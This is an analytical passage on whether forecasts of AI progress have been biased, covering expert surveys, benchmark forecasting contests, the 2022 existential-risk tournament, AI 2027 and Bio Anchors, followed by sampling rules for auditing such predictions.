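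AI Impacts also tested the law by correlating people's ages with the number of years they expected AI to take. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, giving a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so older people did not predict noticeably shorter waits.

This is evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, the hope of being saved from death. AI Impacts points out that the law may still hold for uploading, which would save people more directly than human-level AI would. The test also can't detect other wishes, since someone who wanted AI soon to help her career might give an early date at any age.

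### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 "expert" predictions of human-level AI with 33 "non-expert" ones. They found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put its arrival 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts predicted no differently from non-experts and that there was no sign of experts adding anything of value.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace 2016). It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, with categories such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken this label to mean that the person was an expert. Sotala thought this must have happened, and both authors agreed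 that the finding rested on a mistake.

"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert relied on intuition, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computer speeds would therefore count as a non-expert. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on one occasion and not on another. Grace thought that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and 30 were doubtful for other reasons.

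In the original comparison, predictions based on expert authority looked much like the others. Grace did not find this surprising, since whether people mention their reasons may depend largely on chance.

Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone, but AI Impacts had already sorted its edited data into four groups, which Armstrong used for a new analysis. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were for dates more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of those by AGI researchers.

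The corrected data therefore suggest that the groups did differ and the cluster came largely from AGI researchers and futurists. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages fit groups of 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions. If those sizes are right, the counts are 7 of 13 for AGI researchers and 6 of 22 for other AI researchers, a difference that could be due to chance.

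### What the differences between groups could mean

AI Impacts also compared the groups' median dates, using the first year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Median | Predictions since 2000 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 0 | – | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 7 | 1988 | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 8 | 2031 | 6 | 2030 |
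| Others | 3 | 2036 | 6 | 2101 |

Since 2000, AGI researchers have given a median date for human-level AI that is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The direction of this gap is the same across surveys, but its size varies. In interviews by Alexander Kruel, the medians were 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among 72 people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among 29 of the world's most cited AI authors.

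AGI researchers might give earlier dates than other AI researchers because they want AGI, because they know more about it, or because people who already expect it soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* describes how the last of these could bias forecasts even if nobody's wishes affected them. Suppose students' estimates are spread evenly between 2030 and 2070, and the right answer is 2050. If those who expect AGI before 2050 go to work on it and the rest choose other parts of AI, the two groups' estimates will average 2040 and 2060. That 20-year gap would be close to the actual gap between the groups, and the AGI researchers' estimates would be ten years too early on average.

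AI Impacts' best guess in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) is that selecting people for their optimism makes median predictions about two decades earlier. That would explain the entire gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. But the gap can't confirm this estimate, because AGI researchers having better information could produce the same gap.

Müller and Bostrom's survey provides some evidence that people don't predict human-level AI early simply because they want it. The AGI group, which expected it sooner, gave an average 36% chance that its long-run effects would be bad or extremely bad, compared with 21% among the most cited authors. However, Müller and Bostrom recruited some of the AGI group at a conference on the risks of AGI, so the group may have been unusually worried. Group averages also don't show whether the most hopeful individuals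 gave the earliest dates.

Readers of Armstrong's post suggested testing whether AGI researchers knew more by comparing how well both groups had predicted earlier milestones, such as a computer beating a chess grandmaster. Testing for self-selection would require asking students for their forecasts before they chose a speciality. The database has neither kind of evidence, and it over-represents people who volunteered an exciting prediction.

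### Whether a constant 20-year gap proves bias

If forecasters really had spent decades predicting that human-level AI was 20 years away, whether that showed bias would depend on how the technology arrives. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish problems that steady work can solve ("grind") from those that need a new idea ("insight").

If human-level AI needs a single insight with the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)*ᵗ*. The median horizon is the time at which this falls to one half:

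*t* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*).

If the chance of a breakthrough is 3.4% each year, the median wait is 20 years. Years without a breakthrough don't change the chance for the following year, so an honest forecaster who knows the yearly chance should say "20 years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. Her median date moves one year later every year until the breakthrough comes. The chance of no breakthrough between 1960 and 2012 would be about one in six, so her repeated failures would be unlucky but not strong evidence of bias.

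If progress towards AI comes from grind, the predicted time remaining should shrink as the years pass. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will arrive when computers are 1,000 times as fast, and that their speed doubles every two years. He should predict AI in 20 years. If speeds double on schedule for a decade, he should then predict it in ten. To justify saying 20 again, he would have to conclude that AI needs computers about 32 times as fast as he first thought. He could honestly make that correction once, but if he needs a similar one every decade, he should start allowing for it in advance.

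A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of success should also lower their estimate of it after each year of failure. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, the chance of success next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of no success in the next *m* years is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1. Someone who started counting in 1956 would give a horizon of 21 years in 1976 and 51 years in 2006. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson that applies variations of this rule to AGI. Its central estimates fall around the middle of this century, or as early as the 2030s if it allows for the rapid growth of computing used in AI research. Growing investment could therefore shorten an honest forecaster's horizon while past failures lengthened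 it, and the two effects might roughly cancel out.

Asking forecasters for more than one date would help to separate these explanations. Someone who believes in a constant yearly chance and gives a median of 20 years must also give a 10% chance within about three years and a 90% chance within 66 years. A forecaster who keeps saying "not in the next decade, but probably within 25 years" can't defend that forecast by appealing to a constant yearly chance.

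Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were about 10, 28 and 63 years ahead. If the yearly chance were constant and the 50% date stayed the same, the 10% and 90% dates would be about 4 and 93 years ahead. As a group, the respondents seem to have expected a period of preparation followed by a rising chance of success, so their estimates of the time remaining should have shortened as the years passed, unless they learned that the problem was harder than they had thought.

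AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that there was weak evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive in about 20 years, and little evidence that a bias caused this tendency. Stronger claims have persisted. Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions cluster around 25 years "no matter at what point in time one asks", and Sarma and colleagues still refer to a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias", which they say early expert surveys revealed.

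The early surveys do not fit that description well. In the early 1970s poll, more people chose 50 years or longer than 20 years or less. At a 2006 conference marking the Dartmouth meeting's 50th anniversary, 123 people answered a question about the earliest date machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 7% said within 25 years, while 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median estimate about 37 years away.

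Sarma and colleagues also ask whether a 2023 survey of AI researchers continues the pattern, because its median prediction for human-level AI was 2047, 24 years ahead. But the median in the 2022 survey was 2060, about 38 years ahead.

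## Forecasts of AI progress since 2016 and how they scored

It is too early to tell whether 2047 or 2060 was the better forecast for human-level AI. But since 2016 people have forecast narrower events, such as when a program will write a good history essay or what it will score on a mathematics test, and many of those dates have passed. Most groups underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and knowledge. Forecasts of how AI would affect jobs and public opinion were more often too high, although forecasters badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

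### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median answers with events up to 2023 and judged that six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected and six later.

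The six early milestones, which included transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, arrived four or five years ahead of the median date. The number of late ones is harder to reproduce. By the dates in Alexander's table, five were overdue and still unmet, and two or three others had arrived up to a year late, so the total could be seven or eight. With either total, the researchers showed no strong bias towards dates that were too early or too late. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

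A count made today could differ, because twelve more of the median dates forecast in 2016 fall between 2023 and 2026. They include the dates for a robot that outruns the best humans over five kilometres and a robot that can assemble any Lego set. Each milestone still unmet when its date passes will count as late.

The largest errors may be in the other direction. The researchers' median forecast was 2051 for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a top journal. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer a run of new AI proofs had convinced her that she was wrong, though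 she calls the case less clear than she first thought in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). If AI reaches the 2066 milestone about now, the median forecast will have been about 40 years too late. Counting how many milestones came early or late gives that error the same weight as an error of a few months.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived early and none that were late. The absence of late ones is uninformative, because the earliest median in the new answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023.

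The nine milestones met early count more against the forecasts. Some had been met before the survey began. A program had beaten a champion at poker in 2019, yet respondents didn't expect one good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so early.

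Hope and fear don't explain well why respondents would miss something that had already happened. Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a problem of medium difficulty, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical median moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and would have moved six years if they had a fixed waiting time. If he is right, some of the accuracy in 2016 was luck, because the milestones happened to arrive after about the wait people usually choose. Loosely held opinions would also explain why two wordings of the question about human-level AI produced medians of 2061 and 2138.

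### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so a forecast of the best score on one is easier to judge than a forecast that AI will write a "good" essay. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, which the group had compiled from mathematics competition problems.

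When the record on MATH was 6.9%, the contestants expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Scores for recognising actions in videos also rose somewhat faster than forecast, but progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a program can correctly classify pictures altered to mislead it.

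The direction of the MATH error depended on a single day. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the date that settled the question. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had waited until July. Even a July release would have come years before the contestants expected such a score. They had forecast just over 50% for 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that their forecast was so high.

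Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasts too narrow. But forecasters without that limit were also surprised. Steinhardt had paid for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50.3% even by 2026. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile whatever software he used.

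Some forecasters were more accurate a year later. In July 2022, Steinhardt had forecast slightly too high on MATH, where the June 2023 record of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and too low on MMLU, where the result fell at his 66th. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, judged that the forecasting site Metaculus had done about as well. Hypermind's range included the MATH result but was again much too low on MMLU. If contestants had forecast low because they wanted slow progress, one surprise should not have changed anyone's forecasts, since they would presumably have wanted slow progress just as much a year later.

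### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison of AI specialists with proven forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives results from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The AI rows show the probability each group gave to what happened, and the last two rows show median forecasts.

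| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
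| CO₂ captured from the air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. If each probability is for a result at least as good as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster's probabilities should average about 50% over many questions. On four unrelated questions, an unbiased forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries and 24.6% or less about once in 25. These four questions were closely related, because a better language model tends to do better on all of them, so the evidence of bias is weaker than it would be for unrelated questions.

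The superforecasters erred partly because they hadn't heard about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt thinks many of them didn't know this. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, but not by enough.

Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in every row of the table. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The simplest explanation for both results is that people who work on a technology expect more of it, as the self-rated top experts did in Tichy's Austrian survey. Higher expectations improve accuracy only when the technology progresses enough to justify them, so it would be misleading to judge specialists on the AI questions or the climate questions alone.

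Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, but a no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

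The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to tell whose long-run views to trust, as they had hoped to do. The experts forecast the AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters. They also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Given those correlations, the experts' benchmark results are only a small reason to take their 9% more seriously.

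*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the earlier analysis by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Four months of debate barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their opinion, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts the same thing. But the pattern could also arise without bias, because anyone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is much more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

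### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The site recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
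|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
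| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some of this accuracy came from news that arrived while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% came from combining these opposite errors.

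The Cybench forecast was too low partly because many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since a high score in computer security suggests that a model could help attackers. They were therefore forecasting companies' behaviour as well as models' abilities. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, but OpenAI later reported that many of the problems models failed had faulty tests, which may explain some of the shortfall.

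Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been $21.8 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains about half the error in proportional terms. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even this group expected.

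The forecasters' ranges for revenue were also too narrow. Only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the actual figure, compared with about 86% for three of the benchmarks.

Public concern was the one item on which the typical respondent greatly overestimated AI's effects. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad results, so they may have wanted the public to share their worry or assumed that it soon would. Another possible cause is rounding. Epoch AI suspects that people simply picked 1% or 2%, and because the share began around 0.4%, rounding up even to 1% would more than double it.

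The survey allows a rough test of whether a favoured conclusion harms accuracy. People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Forecasters can disagree about when AI will surpass people without disagreeing much about next year's test scores, because some of them think the tests are a poor measure of general ability.

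A larger panel has continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to collect regular forecasts from AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

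According to a reader's comment on that report, this result is weaker than it sounds because the model was tested on only 15 problems and solved five. The leading models had previously solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a long-run success rate of about 15% to 58%. The forecast was still too low, because the question depended on the best published score. When many models take short tests, one is likely to get a lucky result, and a good forecaster would have allowed for that.

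The panel made a similar error in the spring of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In April the longest task at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Five-sixths of the increase that experts had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. Superforecasters did no better, with a prediction of 3.5 hours.

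Cotra had made the same mistake. By early March, her January forecast for METR's measure at 50% success already looked too cautious.

### A dated scenario and a model of computing power

Forecasts of general AI can't be scored yet, but some include intermediate steps that can. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that quantities such as test scores and revenue had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

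Accuracy varied widely between categories. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The project also concluded that AI had sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because its forecast had started from too high an estimate of the speed-up.

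Two choices strongly affect the overall figure. The first is how to average. The 65% figure weights each category equally, but averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which the project considers a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. Weighting categories equally makes the project's own forecast look worse, so the choice doesn't seem self-serving.

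The score also depends on which curve counts as the prediction for METR's measure. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained a mistake.

The scenario was faster than Kokotajlo and his colleagues' own central forecast, so a pace of 65% does not show that they were biased toward early dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, their rough median was 2028 for an AI that could do all the work of a company's best programmers. The scenario has this happening in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while a date in 2028 would be 33 to 44 months after. If 2028 was right and progress was steady, events should have moved at 52% to 70% of the scenario's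 pace, a range that includes the measured 65%.

The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025, when progress seemed slow, and then slightly earlier by August 2026, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Kokotajlo had published another detailed forecast in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy and lists its main errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years ahead of his forecast. The increase he expected in AI-written propaganda did not happen. Here too, technical progress came sooner than predicted, and an expected social effect did not appear.

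The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Its central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* traces the error to one estimate, the growth rate of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by how efficiently the training uses it.

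The report implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, while the actual figure has been about 10.7. A simple version of the model shows how much this matters. If training a human-level AI needs 10ᵏ times the effective compute of 2020, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

*k* / log₁₀ *g*.

With *k* = 12, the wait is 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 years at the actual one. Most of the difference comes from her assumption that training methods would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.0. Correcting only that assumption shortens the wait to 13 years.

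Cotra's main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. She then lowered this rate because she thought researchers improve methods faster on narrow tests than on the broad abilities that matter. On a logarithmic scale, this reduction accounts for a little under a third of the gap between her figure and the actual one. The rest came from relying on a task that had become too easy to show how fast methods were improving at the frontier. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

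In 2025, John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, which gave a date of about 2030. The evidence shows that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but it can't show that human-level AI will arrive before the 2050s, because the new date is also a forecast.

### Public claims with deadlines

The great majority of the experts' forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) fell far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year.

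*2025 in AI predictions* (2025), the latest in a series of yearly reviews, judges Amodei's claim false in any meaningful sense and Musk's mostly false. It grades one of 12 predictions about 2025 as correct, one as partly correct and ten as wrong or mostly wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. One of the nine, from a user of the social network X, was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

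A collection like this can't measure the bias of AI forecasters in general, and the review says so. People who expect an impressive year are more likely to make a prediction that others notice and write down. Only one of the 12 predictions came with a probability, so a reader has to guess how confident the forecasters were in the other 11. Musk's "probably", for example, could mean anything above 50%.

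The deadlines were also very short, so a prediction that was only slightly early scored as a complete failure. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline. This is the company's own figure and covers only code merged at one AI laboratory, but it makes his claim look more premature than absurd. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the coming year, found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened only after the year had ended.

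Claims about jobs are further from coming true. In 2025 Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that by 2026 AI would probably do any job that a person does at a screen better and more cheaply. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AGI during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, so it is too early to count his forecast as wrong.

### Preference or a misread trend

Wishful thinking is a weak explanation for the errors on MATH. The people who forecast too low included contestants paid for accuracy, superforecasters, AI specialists and a professional team. Steinhardt had thought even the contestants' forecasts were too aggressive. Nobody recorded what these people wanted, but they are unlikely to have all wanted slow progress. They did share the same evidence. When the contest began, few research groups had tried MATH and the best score was 6.9%, so there was almost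 no trend to extend.

The AI Digest respondents made a similar error on revenue. They guessed about half the actual figure, using an old starting point and growth rates that had been reasonable in the past. Most of them believed in rapid progress, and bias from that belief would have made their guesses too high.

Cotra's errors also came mostly from her source, although the part she added by judgement is less clear. She gave a good technical reason for reducing the rate of progress, but someone worried about sounding alarmist might have made the same reduction, and readers can't tell the two apart from the number alone.

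Preference is a more plausible cause when groups with the same evidence disagree. In the 2022 tournament, experts' probabilities for the AI outcomes averaged about 15 percentage points higher than superforecasters'. Knowledge explains some of that gap, since experts were more likely to have heard about Minerva. Attachment to their own field might also explain some of it, as it could for the climate experts' forecasts. If so, that attachment did not come with much optimism, because the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the threat from AI.

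The company heads have the clearest incentive to predict early dates, which help attract investors and staff. Their predictions that have come due were too early. But most of the other failed predictions in the 2025 collection came from people who did not run a major laboratory, and these were also too early. The incentive may have affected what Amodei and Musk said, or they may have believed what many enthusiasts around them believed.

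Forecasts of general AI can't be scored yet because there are no outcomes, so the only evidence of bias is how people revise them. An unbiased forecaster's upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel over time. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel's superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and its experts raised theirs by 0.20. One upward revision could be a reasonable response to a surprising year. The panel is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and a series of upward revisions would be much harder to attribute to chance.

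## Which AI predictions to include and how to judge them

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) quotes an estimate of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, and counts 19 surveys on the subject since 1972. A pool this large contains enough hits and misses to support almost any verdict on whether AI forecasters lean toward early or late dates. An auditor should therefore write down how she will choose and judge predictions before she looks at any outcomes.

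### Who makes predictions and which ones people record

People who expect rapid progress in AI are probably more likely to go into the field, and people in the field make most of the predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* identifies this combination as the problem, because a group's optimism distorts a collection of predictions only if the group makes more than its share of them. About 80% of the surveys on AI Impacts' list went to AI or AGI researchers. People who stay out of the field may be too pessimistic for the same reason, but by less, because there are more of them. Suppose a tenth of people go into AI and expect a milestone 20 years earlier on average than everyone else does, and the average of all estimates is correct. The insiders are then 18 years too early on average, and the outsiders are two years too late.

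Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold, and AI in ten years worries them more than AI in a hundred. Someone who expects nothing important before 2100 has little reason to write about it. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five leave it out. The median of the five published predictions is about 2025, although the median for all ten writers is around 2050.

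Collectors can make this worse by overlooking predictions that something won't happen. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database of 95 AI predictions recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors recorded only the first of these answers, so the figure of 70 years came from the wording of the question.

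An auditor can keep sceptics in the sample by recording what each person's forecast implies about a particular year. "Not by 2029" and "never" are both forecasts that AI won't exist at the end of 2029. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, kept answers of "never" by entering them as 100 million years. Leaving such answers out can make the median much earlier. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers give dates spread evenly between 2030 and 2090, and the other 40 say "never". Leaving out those 40 moves the median from 2080 to 2060.

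AI Impacts very roughly estimated that median dates in public statements are less than a decade earlier than those in surveys. Publicity may not explain the whole gap, because people who volunteer predictions differ from survey respondents in other ways.

### Comparing ways to build a sample

| Sampling rule | What it brings in | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | Claims that people still repeat | Too many striking successes and failures |
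| All statements by listed people | Dull and revised claims as well as bold ones | Depends on who is on the list and who chose to speak |
| Every answer to a survey | People who would never volunteer a date | Low response rates and effects of wording |
| Every forecast in a tournament | Probabilities from many people on the same questions | Organisers choose both the questions and the participants |

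Famous quotations are the worst of these sources for measuring bias, because people rarely repeat a cautious forecast that turned out roughly right. The direction of the distortion also depends on who collects the quotations, since a book about failed hype will quote different people than a book about visionaries.

Listing the people first is better, but the result depends on who is listed. *Timelines to transformative AI*, a review of published forecasts, began with people well known in the field. Many of them had made no recent prediction, and the forecasts it found leaned heavily in one direction. The reviewer suspected a skew toward short timelines and looked for other views, such as those of the economist Robin Hanson. This probably improved the sample, but the sample's balance then depended on the reviewer's idea of a balanced range of opinion.

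Predictions from a list of company heads would obviously lean in one direction. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives reasons not to dismiss their views: they know the most about the next generation of systems, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic. An auditor can include them as a separate group so that readers can see how much they change the result.

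Surveys reach people who have never made a public prediction, but most of those invited don't reply. Grace and colleagues got answers from 15% of the researchers they contacted in 2023. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, they described the survey vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 for taking part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The next survey, with answers from December 2024, had a 10% response rate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that this later survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the conferences and journals used to find respondents.

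In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, including people who expect nothing to happen, but the mix of participants still affects the average. The 2022 tournament on existential risks had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. On the four AI outcomes, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. A group with four superforecasters to every domain expert would have averaged 13%, and a group with the reverse ratio would have averaged 22%.

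### Counting people or counting claims

Some forecasters make one prediction in their lives and others make one a month, so measured accuracy depends on whether each claim or each person gets equal weight. Suppose eight people each made a single dated claim about AI, and four were right. Two enthusiasts each made 11 claims, and each was right once. The accuracy rate is 20% (six of 30) if every claim counts equally, and 42% if every person does.

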